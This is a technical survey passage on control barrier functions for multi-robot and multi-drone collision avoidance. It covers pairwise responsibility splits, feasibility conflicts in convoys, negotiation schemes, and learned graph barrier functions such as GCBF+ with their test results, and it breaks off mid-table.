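A robot that assumes the other will also brake may brake too late. If it starts to brake when they are 4.5 m apart and the other robot does not, the gap shrinks to the safety distance after 1.2 seconds, when they are still closing at 2.8 m/s.

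A neighbour that has broken down and stands still does no harm under velocity control, because a robot with zero velocity satisfies its half of the constraint. With acceleration limits, it can cause a collision. The barrier function of Wang and colleagues relies on both robots' acceleration, so a standing robot would have to back away to do its share. Suppose a robot approaches a broken-down one at 2 m/s, with equal shares and γ = 4 s/m². Its filter first intervenes about 1.85 m before the safety margin, but the robot needs 2 m to stop. If the filter instead assumed that the neighbour could not accelerate, it would treat the broken-down robot like the wall in the earlier example. For a neighbour that keeps coming at constant speed, the same assumption leads to the 8.5 m calculated above.

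Some methods are designed for the worst a neighbour could do. *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2026) studies aircraft evading pursuers. Its barrier condition must hold for every control available to the pursuers and every disturbance within a given limit, so an aircraft that satisfies it does not have to predict what the pursuers will do.

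Such a guarantee requires more space between agents. If two agents are 1.2 m apart and each knows only that the other's top speed is 0.5 m/s, each must retreat at 0.317 m/s to be safe in the worst case, even if the other is standing still. They may stand still only once they are at least 1.62 m apart. Even this rule cannot prevent a collision if the neighbour is faster than the agent and there is no room to move aside, because at the safety distance the agent has to retreat as fast as the neighbour can advance. According to Zhang and colleagues, a method becomes too cautious if it treats every neighbour as uncooperative, but risks collisions if it treats obstacles as cooperative.

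A worst-case proof also covers a robot with a broken controller, whatever the fault, but only if the robot stays within the speed and acceleration limits the proof assumes.

*Vehicle Safety of the Velocity Obstacle Algorithm* also considers a vehicle that must avoid collisions itself. Earlier analyses assumed constant velocities or particular types of path. The paper derives safety conditions without these assumptions, including for vehicles with limited turning rates. *V-RVO* (2021), which combines buffered Voronoi cells with reciprocal velocity obstacles, offers a more modest guarantee called passive-friendly safety. This generally means that an agent stops before any collision and leaves others enough room to stop too, although another agent can still drive into it.

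### Giving the duty to someone else

If one agent in a pair can't be relied on, another may be able to take over its share of the responsibility. *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (2025) lets agents bid for the duty of enforcing each constraint, so each agent handles fewer constraints. The agents must communicate to run the auction.

*Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (2026) uses a central calculation to assign responsibility for avoiding collisions. An agent that takes on the whole collision-avoidance constraint for a pair needs an estimate of the other agent's acceleration. The paper's safety theorem holds only if this estimate never understates how hard the other agent accelerates towards the responsible one. A cautious bound meets this condition, but a prediction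 of the average acceleration may not.

Pedestrians and human drivers will not take part in an auction. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Safety Critical Control among Uncontrollable Agents Using Reconstructed Control Barrier Functions*, design a method for teams that move among them. It starts from the observation that a half split cannot work here, because nobody can make a pedestrian satisfy the other half. The robots compensate in three steps:

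1. Each robot estimates the states of all the other agents, including the people, from what it senses and from the estimates of robots connected to it.
2. It puts these estimates into the barrier function and subtracts a correction, which adapts over time to allow for estimation errors.
3. Its safety filter enforces the barrier condition for this corrected function.

Peng and colleagues prove that if the robots satisfy their own corrected conditions, the original joint condition also holds, without requiring anything of the uncontrollable agents. But the proof assumes more than local observation. The robots must form a connected communication network, at least one of them must know the state of each uncontrollable agent, and every robot must know the current value of the joint barrier function. The team must also start strictly inside the safe set.

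The proof assumes that every agent's control has a bounded effect, but the robots need not know the bound. The definition of the barrier function allows controls of any size, so a function that meets this definition may require more braking than a robot limited to 1 m/s² can produce. The method changes which agents do the avoiding, but the robot in the aisle would still need its 8.5 m and free space behind it.

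Another approach is to estimate how much responsibility people actually take for avoiding collisions. *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (2024) defines an agent's responsibility as its willingness to deviate from the control it wants to avoid a collision. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) learns these shares as probabilities. A car could use these estimates to predict how far a typical driver will give way, but they don't guarantee that the next driver will do the same.

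### Predicting a neighbour from past errors

A robot can predict what its neighbour will do and leave a margin for error, instead of trusting the neighbour blindly or assuming the worst. Conformal prediction sets that margin from past errors. Suppose a robot has recorded 99 errors of its predictor, each from a separate encounter, and takes the 95th smallest as its margin. If the next encounter is exchangeable with the earlier ones, which roughly means that it comes from the same source and the order doesn't matter, there is at least a 95% chance that the prediction error will be no larger than that margin. Using this method doesn't require knowing how the predictor works.

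Interaction undermines that condition. When the robot adopts a larger safety allowance, it moves differently and people respond differently, so the old errors describe behaviour that no longer occurs. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because new error data change the robot's behaviour, which then requires new data. The paper's method updates the robot's behaviour in rounds and uses a form of conformal prediction that tolerates some change in the data.

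*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) also alternates between adjusting the controller and recalibrating the errors, and gives conditions under which this process converges. In simulations with two and three agents, the method raised success rates by up to 9.6% compared with other conformal methods. These results are evidence only for small groups, and the convergence conditions depend on a model of how neighbours react.

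Huriot and Sibai (2024), in *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors*, avoid the assumption about exchangeable data altogether. Their robot predicts its neighbours' trajectories for a short interval and puts the predictions into its barrier constraints. It adds a number λ to each constraint, where a lower λ makes the constraint stricter. After the interval, the robot learns where its neighbours really went, computes a loss l_k and updates

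λ_(k+1) = λ_k + η(ε − l_k).

Here ε is the target for the average loss and η is the learning rate. The loss measures how much looser the constraint was than one based on the true trajectories, for the worst neighbour and the worst moment in the interval. It lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and a negative loss means the constraint was stricter than necessary. If the loss exceeds the target, λ falls.

Their theorem says that after K intervals the average loss is at most

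ε + (λ_1 − λ_safe + η)/(ηK),

where λ_safe is a value low enough to keep the loss on target. The second term shrinks as K grows. The result holds for any sequence of predictions and trajectories, provided that prediction errors have some upper bound and the filter always finds a solution.

This bound applies only to the average loss. If nine intervals have a loss of −0.05 and one has a loss of 0.45, the average is zero, but a collision could still happen in the interval with the high loss. Huriot and Sibai state that their approach does not guarantee collision avoidance.

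They tested it by placing a virtual robot among pedestrians in the Stanford Drone Dataset, a collection of overhead videos of the university campus. In one scene, they counted the video frames in which the robot was in collision:

| Controller | Frames in collision | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|
| Target loss −0.4 | 0 | 19.2 s |
| Target loss −0.2 | 0 | 19.2 s |
| Target loss 0 | 4 | 19.2 s |
| Target loss 0.2 | 0 | 18.6 s |
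| Target loss 0.4 | 18 | 14.6 s |
| Same predictor, λ fixed at 0 | 14 | 13.9 s |
| Perfect prediction, λ fixed at 0 | 13 | 13.9 s |

The strict targets prevented collisions in this scene but made the robot take about 5 seconds longer. The number of collisions does not rise steadily with the target, so any single row is weak evidence. Even a negative target did not rule out collisions. In a second scene with a target of −0.25, the adaptive controller was in collision for 2 to 6 frames, compared with 13 for the same predictor without adaptation.

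The robot with perfect predictions collided because a separate controller took time to reach the safe velocity set by its filter. Some of the collisions therefore came from this delay rather than from errors in predicting its neighbours' motion. The pedestrians were recordings and could not react to the robot, so the experiment did not test what happens when each side adapts to the other.

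## Does avoiding each neighbour keep the whole group safe?

Wang and colleagues prove that the pairwise rules described so far are enough to keep a group of any size safe. If every pair starts with h_ij ≥ 0 and the controls satisfy every pair's barrier condition at all times, no agents collide, because any collision would involve at least one pair.

An agent with 20 neighbours must satisfy 20 constraints with one control. The definition of a barrier function ensures that each constraint can be satisfied on its own, but not that a single control can satisfy them all.

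### Standing still

This problem does not arise for agents that control their velocities and use the half split. An agent's half of each pairwise constraint limits only how fast it approaches that neighbour, and the limit is never below zero while the pair is safe. Standing still satisfies every constraint, however many neighbours there are and wherever they stand, so the filter always has a solution and the guarantee covers the whole group. At the 1.2 m spacing of the earlier two-agent example, an agent surrounded by neighbours can still move at up to 0.092 m/s in any direction.

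This result depends on each neighbour doing its half of the avoidance. Suppose instead that an agent has to be ready for either of two neighbours to approach at 0.5 m/s, one 1.2 m to its left and the other 1.2 m to its right. It would then have to move away from both at 0.317 m/s, which is impossible because they are on opposite sides.

### A convoy in the aisle

Robots with momentum cannot stop instantly. Suppose three of them drive in the same direction along the aisle. Each can brake or accelerate at 1 m/s², the safety distance is 0.5 m and γ is 4 s/m².

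| Robot | Position | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Rear | 0 m | 2 m/s |
| Middle | 0.6 m | 2 m/s |
| Front | 1.4 m | 1 m/s |

On a line, the barrier function of Wang and colleagues becomes h = 2√s − c for these robots, where s is the distance between two robots minus D and c is the speed at which they approach each other. It is positive for all three pairs. With equal shares, each robot in a pair must help to reduce c at a rate of at least

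½(c/√s − γh³).

The robot behind does this by braking, and the robot in front by accelerating. A negative value means a robot may make things worse at up to that rate.

For the middle and front robots, s = 0.3 m and c = 1 m/s, so the middle robot must brake at 0.91 m/s² or more. For the rear and middle robots, s = 0.1 m and c = 0. The formula gives −0.51 m/s², so the middle robot may brake at no more than 0.51 m/s². No control satisfies both constraints, so the filter cannot return one.

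The three robots can still avoid a collision. The joint condition for the rear pair lets the middle robot brake at 0.91 m/s² as long as the rear robot accelerates at no more than 0.10 m/s². The equal split lets the rear robot accelerate at up to 0.51 m/s², and the middle robot has to allow for that even if the rear robot is not going to speed up.

### When no control would help

From a different starting state, no split works. The robots start at 0, 0.8 and 1.6 m, with speeds of 2, 1 and 0 m/s. Again h is positive for all three pairs. But the middle robot must brake at 0.91 m/s² to avoid the robot in front and, at the same time, accelerate at 0.91 m/s² to avoid the one behind.

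Suppose the rear robot brakes as hard as it can and the front robot accelerates as hard as it can. The distance between them after t seconds is 1.6 − 2t + t² metres. They need to stay 1 m apart, because the middle robot needs 0.5 m on either side, but the distance falls below 1 m after 0.37 seconds. The constraint for the outer pair doesn't account for the middle robot and requires only 0.5 m between them. The distance never falls below 0.6 m, so that constraint is never violated.

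The problem remains in two dimensions, even though the middle robot could escape sideways in an open hall. Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, give an example with air taxis, which must fly at 60 knots or more and can turn by at most 0.1 radians per second. For each pair they compute the maximal safe set, the set of all states from which two aircraft can still avoid each other if both do their best. No barrier function for pairs could certify more states. Two aircraft that start near the edge of this set pass each other safely. When a third joins, every pair starts inside its maximal safe set and all three try to avoid a collision, but they still come closer than the safety distance.

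Choi and colleagues call such states leaky corners. Autenrieb and Spiller (2025), in *Decentralized CBF-based Safety Filters for Collision Avoidance of Cooperative Missile Systems*, use the same name for states in which the constraints rule out every control input even though the vehicles could physically stay apart, as in the convoy. Better coordination can resolve the conflict in the convoy, but the robots have to avoid entering the states Choi and colleagues describe.

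Finding those states takes a lot of computation. The relative state of two air taxis consists of five numbers, and Choi and colleagues computed the maximal safe set within an hour on a graphics processor. Three air taxis need nine numbers, so a grid with 50 values for each number has 6.25 million times as many points. According to the paper, finding leaky corners without this full calculation is an open problem.

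### Agents out of sight

Suppose the rear robot in the convoy has a sensor range of only 1 m. It detects the middle robot but not the front one, so it cannot detect what makes the middle robot brake. Because each agent responds to its neighbours, which respond to their own neighbours, an agent's motion can depend on others far outside its sensing radius.

A local proof can still hold in this case. If an agent's constraint holds for every control its neighbour could apply, it doesn't matter why the neighbour chooses one. The proof also holds if the neighbour must satisfy its own share of the constraint. For example, if two velocity-controlled agents are 2 m apart, with D = 1 m and α(h) = h, each agent's share stops it from approaching the other at more than 0.375 m/s, even when it swerves to avoid a third agent. The third agent cannot force it to approach faster, because the swerving agent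 can always stand still.

When agents have momentum, an unseen agent can prevent a neighbour from doing its share to avoid a collision. In the convoy, a front robot that the rear robot does not detect prevents the middle robot from doing its share to avoid the rear one. The proof for the rear pair is correct, but it assumes that the middle robot does its share, and neither the rear robot's sensor nor its filter can reveal why that assumption has become false. The middle robot's conflict could in turn depend on a fourth robot that prevents the front one from accelerating away.

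### Shifting the shares

The convoy would be safe if the rear and middle robots could change how they split their constraint. Mestres, Nieto-Granda and Cortés (2024), in *Distributed Safe Navigation of Multi-Agent Systems using Control Barrier Function-Based Controllers*, let neighbours do this by exchanging messages. Write the joint constraint as g_i(u_i) + g_j(u_j) ≤ 0, where each term contains only one agent's control. Each agent keeps an adjustable number z for that constraint, and the two agents enforce

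- g_i(u_i) + (z_i − z_j) ≤ 0;
- g_j(u_j) + (z_j − z_i) ≤ 0.

Adding the two lines cancels the z terms and leaves the joint constraint, which therefore holds for any values of z, including the poor ones at the start of a negotiation. In the convoy, z could shift about 0.4 m/s² of the duty from the middle robot to the rear one. The middle robot could then brake at 0.91 m/s², and the rear robot would only have to keep its acceleration at or below 0.10 m/s².

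A distributed optimisation algorithm updates the z values while the robots drive, to find the controls that satisfy every constraint with the smallest total change to the nominal commands. Mestres and colleagues prove that the constraints hold throughout, and that the controls come close to this optimum if the algorithm starts near it and runs fast enough compared with the robots' motion.

Mestres and colleagues assume that the team's problem has a solution in every joint state, and that each robot's own problem has one for every value of z. Taken literally, the second assumption fails for a robot directly between two others, because large enough values of z would require it to back away from both. They note that a robot's problem is often feasible when z is near its optimum, and leave the exact conditions to future work.

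Their tests succeeded but were small. The simulations used wheeled robots in groups of five and three, and the laboratory run used three. In the motion model, the robots set their speed directly, so the theory behind these tests does not cover the momentum that causes the conflict in the convoy.

### Asking neighbours for help

Agents can also negotiate over the controls themselves. Butler, Leung and Paré (2023), in *Collaborative Safe Formation Control for Coupled Multi-Agent Systems*, study formations in which each agent's controller responds to its neighbours, so a neighbour's control soon affects the agent's own motion. Their collaborative barrier function accounts for this effect and requires only that the agent and its neighbours together have controls that keep the agent safe.

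Each agent first calculates its safety capability, which is what remains of its barrier condition when it does the best it can by itself. If the result is negative, the agent has a deficit and asks for help in rounds:

1. It divides the deficit among its neighbours and sends each a request.
2. Each neighbour looks for a control within its limits that satisfies all the requests it has received. If none exists, it chooses a compromise.
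3. The neighbour reports how much of the request it cannot meet, and the agent passes the remainder to other neighbours.

When there are several obstacles, the agent bases its requests on the control that maximizes the smallest improvement across the constraints. It also treats other agents within sensing range as obstacles.

The full version, *Collaborative Safety-Critical Formation Control with Obstacle Avoidance* (Butler, Leung and Paré, 2024), proves that the agents stay safe if the algorithm leaves every agent with at least one permitted control at every moment. A separate result shows that an agent can satisfy all its requests if moving in some single direction would help with every one of them. But this result assumes that the control can be as large as necessary, so a robot limited to 1 m/s² may not be able to apply it.

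Butler and colleagues also state that such a direction always exists if an agent receives no more requests than its control has dimensions, for example two requests for a robot on a floor. This is false when the two requests point in exactly opposite directions, as they do when a robot is squeezed between two others.

The number of rounds matters because the agents keep moving while they negotiate. The paper proves that they reach agreement in linear time if each agent has one obstacle and the communication network is a tree, meaning it has no loops. For fully connected networks and several obstacles, the evidence comes from simulations with up to eight agents.

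### Keeping clear of the conflict

Negotiation cannot help once the outer robots are too close for the middle one to fit between them. Wang and colleagues propose a stricter barrier function, which requires enough room between two robots for both to brake to a stop. If the filter still finds no solution, the robot brakes as hard as it can until it stops. In the convoy, a robot driving at 2 m/s must then stay 2.5 m behind the next one even if both drive at the same speed, whereas the original function allows 0.5 m.

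Wang and colleagues present this as a proof that a safe control always exists. The lemma behind it covers two robots that start braking at the same moment. The proof does not cover the case where one robot brakes because its filter has failed, while its neighbour, whose filter still has a solution, drives on. Their simulation of the stricter function involved only two robots, so it could not produce a conflict between neighbours. It did show the function's drawback, as the filter intervened for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.5.

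Choi and colleagues limit the number of close neighbours instead. They argue that an agent avoids conflicts if every neighbour is inside the pairwise safe set and at most one is close enough to force a collision through its worst possible action. The agent can then devote its control to that neighbour, while the others stay clear of the agent whatever it does.

They prove this for one agent and its neighbours, but point out that the neighbours' own manoeuvres may still conflict with each other. The proof also relies on the more distant neighbours to avoid the agent, whereas the set it uses assumes that the agent avoids them. This makes no difference for identical double integrators, but it can for aircraft with different speeds and headings.

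Choi and colleagues use reinforcement learning, which trains agents through rewards and penalties. An agent is penalised when more than one other agent is approaching within a set conflict range. A safety filter then handles only the most urgent neighbour. For small drones with a safety distance of 0.5 m, Choi and colleagues list a conflict range of 1 m, which matches the head-on braking formula at the drones' normal speed of 0.5 m/s. At their top speed of 1 m/s, with acceleration limited to 0.5 m/s², two drones need 2.5 m even if both brake, so the penalty would start too late. Choi and colleagues report far fewer conflicts than with methods that lack these layers, but this observation about trained agents does not prove feasibility for a whole group.

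### Choosing which constraint to relax

If a conflict occurs anyway, the filter still has to return a control. Autenrieb and Spiller design a filter for missiles that intercept several targets at once and must not hit each other. Each missile's filter includes a neighbour only if it is within a set range and the two would pass too close at their present velocities. For a single pair, they prove that a control within the acceleration limit u_max exists if the safety distance is greater than v_max²/u_max, where v_max is the top speed.

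For several neighbours, Autenrieb and Spiller add a slack variable to each constraint, a number that loosens the constraint but adds a penalty to the optimisation. The penalty is higher for neighbours that are near or will soon be at their closest point, so the filter tends to loosen the constraints for less urgent ones. The optimisation therefore always has a solution, but the guarantee no longer holds for any pair whose constraint has been loosened. The optimisation also has no explicit acceleration limit. The pairwise analysis is meant to compensate for this when there is one neighbour, but with several the filter may command more acceleration than the missile can produce.

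The filter also has to predict what each neighbour will do. It assumes that the neighbour will mirror the missile's own avoidance if the two share a communication link, and hold its course if they don't. But a neighbour caught between two missiles cannot mirror both, and one that swerves to avoid a third missile, which the first cannot see, may neither mirror the first nor hold its course.

Autenrieb and Spiller tested the filter in one simulated engagement with three missiles and three targets. Two of the missiles collided after 6.43 seconds without the filter, but all three reached their targets with it. The third missile stayed well away from the other two, so the run did not test conflicting constraints. The theorem also does not cover this run, because at 306 m/s and 40 g it requires a safety distance of more than 239 m, and the two missiles that collided without the filter started 200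 m apart. This requirement is stricter than necessary because the derivation replaces a term that is never positive with 4v_max². Without that step, the proof for two cooperating missiles would work with any positive safety distance.

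## Can one certificate cover any number of agents and changing neighbours?

With pairwise barrier functions, an agent with 20 neighbours needs one control that satisfies 20 constraints, and sometimes no such control exists. An alternative is to give each agent a single function of its whole neighbourhood. The agent then has one constraint however many neighbours it has, and the function can reflect that a robot squeezed between two others has less freedom than a robot beside one.

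Such a function has to cope with a list of neighbours whose length changes as the agents move. Suppose the safety distance is 0.5 m and the sensing radius is 2 m. Each agent has a crowding budget of 1, and every neighbour in range uses up some of it:

h_i = 1 − Σ (D/d_ij)²,

where d_ij is the distance to neighbour j. While h_i is zero or positive, no neighbour is closer than D, because a neighbour at D uses up the whole budget by itself. An agent with neighbours at 0.6 m and 1 m has h = 0.056. When a third neighbour comes within 2 m, it takes 0.0625 and h drops at once to −0.007. All four agents may have met their barrier conditions until then. The proof fails anyway, because the condition limits how fast h may fall but does not rule out a jump.

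The remedy is to phase in each neighbour's term by multiplying it by (1 − d²/R²)² and rescaling so that a neighbour at D still uses the whole budget. This factor and its slope are both zero at distance R, so a new neighbour now uses none of the budget at 2 m and only 0.0007 at 1.9 m. For a similar reason, Squires and colleagues flattened their barrier function for aircraft so that its value stayed constant out of range.

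### A function of one neighbourhood

Zhang and colleagues turn this idea into a general definition, the graph control barrier function (GCBF). The graph has a node for each agent and a link wherever one agent senses another. The function h takes the states of agent i and its neighbours, up to a fixed number M of nodes, and a constant fills any empty places. It is a GCBF if there is a control rule under which, at every joint state, every agent i satisfies

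Σ_j (∂h/∂x_j) · ẋ_j ≥ −α(h).

The sum runs over agent i and its neighbours, x_j is the state of agent j and ẋ_j is its rate of change, so the left-hand side is simply dh/dt. Two more conditions apply at the edge of the sensing range:

1. The slope of h with respect to any neighbour at distance R or more is zero.
2. Removing those neighbours from the list does not change h.

The first condition stops the rate of change of h from jumping when a neighbour comes or goes, and the second stops h itself from jumping. The faded crowding budget meets both conditions.

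A fixed M is enough because only a limited number of agents can fit within sensing range while keeping their safety distance. In the paper's experiments, the sensing radius is 0.5 and each agent has a radius of 0.05, in simulation units. On a flat floor, the discs of all agents in range must fit inside a circle of radius 0.55, which has 121 times the area of one disc. Fewer than 121 agents can therefore be in range without a collision, even if thousands share the floor.

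### Why the number of agents drops out

The theorem considers the joint states in which every agent has h ≥ 0. If the team starts in one of them, it never collides, whatever its size, provided that these premises hold:

- **A valid function.** h meets the definition above at every joint state, and no state in which every agent has h ≥ 0 contains a collision.
- **A safe start.** Every agent begins with h ≥ 0. It is not enough that no agents overlap, since some may already be too fast to stop.
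- **Sufficient range.** Once an obstacle comes into view, some control can still keep the agent safe. With R = 0.5 and a safety distance of 0.1, the head-on braking formula requires v²/a to be at most 0.4.
- **Suitable controls.** The controls vary smoothly enough with the state and satisfy every agent's condition at all times.

The paper also assumes, for simplicity, that all agents have the same motion model. The proof then takes four steps:

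1. Divide time at the moments when any agent's list of neighbours changes.
2. Between two such moments, the barrier condition keeps every h at zero or above.
3. At the moment of change h does not jump, so the next interval also begins with h ≥ 0.
4. Repeating this argument covers all later time, and h ≥ 0 for every agent excludes a collision.

The third step of the published proof sets the rate of change of h to zero whenever the list of neighbours changes, which is wrong if other neighbours are moving. The result still holds because the two conditions at distance R make the rate the same just before and just after the change.

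None of these steps depends on how many agents there are. The condition for agent i involves its neighbours' movements, and each neighbour reacts only to agents within R of itself, so agents more than 2R from agent i don't affect the condition. With the dimensions above, at most 440 agents fit within that distance. A function and control rule that satisfied the condition for every arrangement of up to 440 agents would therefore satisfy it for any number of agents.

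The proof does not cover obstacles as GCBF+ represents them, by the points where the beams of a lidar, a laser distance sensor, hit a surface. Step 3 assumes that a node can leave the list only at distance R, which is true of agents because they move continuously. But when a robot drives past a pillar at a distance of 0.3, a beam slides off the pillar's edge, its hit point vanishes well inside the range, and h may jump.

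### A condition that no agent can check alone

The function h uses only local observations, but its rate of change also depends on what the neighbours do. In the earlier example, the agent has neighbours at 0.6 m and 1 m, and the faded budget gives h = 0.19. If α(h) = h and both the agent and its nearer neighbour stand still, the farther neighbour can approach at up to 0.35 m/s without violating the agent's condition. At 0.5 m/s it would violate the condition, even though the agent has not moved.

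To check its condition in advance, an agent would need to know the controls its neighbours are about to choose. Those controls depend on the neighbours' own neighbours, some of which the agent may not see. The agent can detect a violation only afterwards, by comparing h at two successive moments.

A central computer could solve the problem by choosing all controls together. Zhang and colleagues formulate this as a quadratic program that finds the controls closest to the nominal ones while satisfying every agent's condition. The program needs the whole team's state, so they use it only during training. In operation, each agent uses a neural network, called its policy, to compute a control from local observations alone. According to Zhang and colleagues, the condition then holds if all the other agents follow the same policy as in training.

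This requirement is stricter than reciprocity under the half split, where a neighbour can use any controller that satisfies its half of the constraint, and each agent can check its own half. With GCBF+, a careful neighbour could still invalidate the certificate by moving differently from the trained policy. Even updating the software on half of a fleet would create combinations that the training never covered.

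### Learning the function and the controller together

For agents that control their velocities, a hand-built function such as the faded budget is enough, because the budgets stay constant if all the agents stand still. With momentum or complicated dynamics, suitable functions are hard to find by hand, so researchers train neural networks instead.

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, trained one network as the barrier function and another as the controller. They describe the local conditions as a contract among the agents: if every agent keeps its own, the whole team is safe. Training lowers a loss, a number that adds up violations of the contract over sampled states. It has three safety terms:

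- for states labelled safe, the amount by which h falls short of a small margin γ;
- for states labelled unsafe, the amount by which h exceeds −γ;
- for the rate condition, the amount by which dh/dt + α(h) falls short of γ.

GCBF+ uses γ = 0.02 and α(h) = h. If a sampled state has h = 0.1 and h is falling at 0.15 per second, then dh/dt + α(h) is −0.05, which is 0.07 below the margin γ. Training adjusts both networks to reduce this shortfall. Because dh/dt also depends on the neighbours' controls, the correction adjusts the neighbours' controllers too.

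The programs estimate dh/dt from the difference in h between two time steps, so a jump in h would corrupt the training as well as the proof. With steps of 0.03 seconds, the drop of 0.0625 in the first example would give an estimated dh/dt of about −2 per second. Qin and colleagues combine neighbours by taking the largest value of each feature. This works for any number of neighbours in any order, but it does not gradually reduce a neighbour's influence to zero as it approaches the edge of the range.

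*Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (Zhang, Garg and Fan, 2023) introduced the first GCBF. It weights each neighbour by attention, a learned measure of its importance, and distinguishes agents from obstacles. The paper's theorem covers only a fixed number of agents. The method also had two problems that GCBF+ was designed to fix.

One was a conflict within the 2023 loss, which combines safety terms with a penalty for deviating from the nominal controller. The nominal controller ignores collisions. When its command is unsafe, no controller can satisfy both parts of the loss, so the result depends on how the designer weights them. GCBF+ instead compares the learned controller with the solution of the central quadratic program, which is already a compromise between reaching the goal and staying safe, so in principle the whole loss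 can fall to zero. If the program has no solution during training, GCBF+ relaxes the constraints and adds a penalty.

The other problem was how the first GCBF labelled states, since it required h to be positive in every state without a collision. This is impossible for agents with momentum, because an agent that has not yet hit anything may already be unable to stop in time.

GCBF+ therefore tests whether an agent can stay safe by simulating the current policy for T steps from a sampled state. If the agent avoids collisions throughout, the state counts as safe. If the agent is already in a collision, the state counts as unsafe. All other states remain unlabelled. T is 32 except for agents that control their velocities, so with steps of 0.03 seconds the simulation covers 0.96 seconds. A state that leads to an unavoidable collision after 1.5 seconds would still count as safe. In the double-integrator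 tests, cutting T to 4 lowered the safety rate, while raising it to 64 kept all agents safe but left 2% short of their goals.

All of this happens centrally before deployment and takes about three hours on a desktop computer with one graphics card. Each agent then receives a copy of the 1.5-megabyte policy and needs no messages from the others.

### A low loss does not establish the premise

The loss covers only sampled states, so even a perfect score does not show that the function is valid everywhere. If a check of one million independent samples finds no violation, up to about 3 in a million states could still violate the condition, at 95% confidence. A team of 1,000 agents that updates every 0.03 seconds goes through about 33,000 agent states per second, so this rate would allow a violation about every 10 seconds. A violation does not necessarily lead to a collision, but the theorem no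 longer applies when one occurs.

That estimate also assumes that the team encounters the same kinds of states as those sampled. Qin and colleagues give a statistical bound on errors for new data from the training distribution, but note that the bound doesn't cover the states the finished controller leads to. They reduce this mismatch by repeatedly collecting new data with the latest controller, but acknowledge that the conditions can still fail in testing even when they hold on all training samples.

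The two conditions at distance R also hold only approximately in GCBF+. In recorded trajectories, a neighbour's attention weight approached zero as its distance approached R, although no term in the loss required this. But the weights come from a softmax, which gives every neighbour with a finite score a weight above zero. A designer could enforce the conditions exactly by multiplying each neighbour's contribution by a factor like the one in the faded budget.

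### From 8 agents to 1,024

Zhang and colleagues trained GCBF+ with 8 agents and 8 obstacles and then tested it with up to 1,024 agents. They used five motion models: single integrators, double integrators, a version of the Dubins car that can also change speed, simplified drones and a detailed model of the small Crazyflie drone. In each setting, they tested each of three separately trained policies on 32 random arrangements of starting points and goals, for a total of 96 runs.

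The tests were also far more crowded than the training. In training on the floor, agents started at random positions in a square of side 4, each with about 0.3 other agents in range on average. In the test with 1,024 agents in a square of side 8, the average was about 12, which is more than the 7 that any agent could have had in range during training.

GCBF+ performed better at this than most rival methods, and the paper reports a safety rate above 80% with more than 1,000 agents. That is a good result for a policy trained with 8 agents, but a rate of 80% would mean about 200 of 1,024 agents collided. In each collision, some premise of the theorem did not hold. The trained function may have violated its condition, the random start may have been outside the safe set, or the controls may have changed too slowly between time steps.

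A second set of tests varied the number of obstacles. With double integrators and simplified drones, more than 98% of agents reached their goals without a collision, even with 1,024 agents and 128 obstacles. But these tests were much less crowded. On the floor, 1,024 agents shared a square of side 32, so each had on average fewer than one other agent in range at the start. All methods did worse with the cars and the detailed drones, which have nonlinear dynamics. For these, the paper reports a success rate above 55% for GCBF+ and below 10% for the first GCBF.

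The other methods failed in different ways:

- InforMARL, a reinforcement learning method, got nearly all agents to their goals but became much less safe in crowds.
- A predictive controller had low safety rates because it assumed that neighbours would keep their present velocity.
- Hand-built barrier functions with a cautious setting were about as safe as GCBF+, but many agents did not reach their goals. With a looser setting they demanded more than the motors could deliver, and safety suffered.

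The hand-built functions in these main tests ignored motor limits. In a separate comparison for double integrators, Zhang and colleagues used Wang, Ames and Egerstedt's emergency braking rule and their barrier function, which accounts for acceleration limits. The safety rate was close to 100%, but few agents reached their goals. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the remaining collisions come from the simulation's time steps. Another possible cause is the gap in the braking rule's proof, described earlier.

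GCBF+ also brought a smaller share of agents to their goals as crowds grew, because its nominal controller cannot resolve deadlocks. Among 1,024 double integrators, about 90% arrived within ten times the time they would have needed with the nominal controller.

In the earlier tests of Zhang, Garg and Fan, success depended on how often agents met. When they enlarged the space along with the team and limited each agent's journey to 4 units, the success rate of the first GCBF stayed at or above 97.1% for all three motion models. Longer journeys at the same density lowered the rate. A high success rate with 1,000 agents may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate after another 1,000 are added to the same space.

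Results from different papers are also hard to compare. Qin and colleagues measured the share of time that agents spent in safe states, while the two GCBF papers measured the share of agents that never collided. If every agent in a run collides for 1% of the time, the first measure gives 99% and the second gives 0%.

In hardware tests, six Crazyflie drones exchanged places in 32 trials without a collision, which is still compatible with a failure rate of about 9% per trial. Other trials included obstacles, one of them moved by a person, and landings on moving ground robots. A laptop computed all the commands from the drones' estimated states and simulated the lidar for the obstacle tests. The trials show that the policy can fly real drones, but they did not test it with onboard sensors.

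### Certificates that turn with the scene

Rotating an entire scene by 90 degrees, including all the agents, velocities and goals, does not change how safe it is. An ordinary neural network has to learn this symmetry from many examples. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (Bousias, Lindemann and Pappas, 2025) builds it into the networks. The barrier function is invariant, meaning that it gives the rotated scene the same value, and the policy is equivariant, meaning that its commands rotate with the scene.

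To achieve this, each agent expresses its observations in its own frame, passes them through an ordinary network, and converts the resulting command back to the original frame. For drones, the method uses shifts in any direction and rotations about the vertical axis. It leaves out other rotations because they would tilt the scene relative to gravity and change how the drones fly.

Bousias and colleagues prove that if the barrier condition holds in one arrangement, it also holds in every shifted or rotated copy, so one training example can stand in for many. They also argue that any valid function on a symmetric safe set has a symmetric counterpart, which they construct by averaging over all transformed copies. That average is well defined for rotations, but not for shifts over an unlimited space, because the set of all shifts has infinite volume. For shifts it is simpler to use relative positions,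 as GCBF+ already does.

Their simulations also provide an independent test of the earlier methods. They placed growing swarms of drones in a cube of side 4 without obstacles and ran 50 episodes for each size:

| Drones | First GCBF: safe | GCBF+: safe | GCBF+: reached goal |
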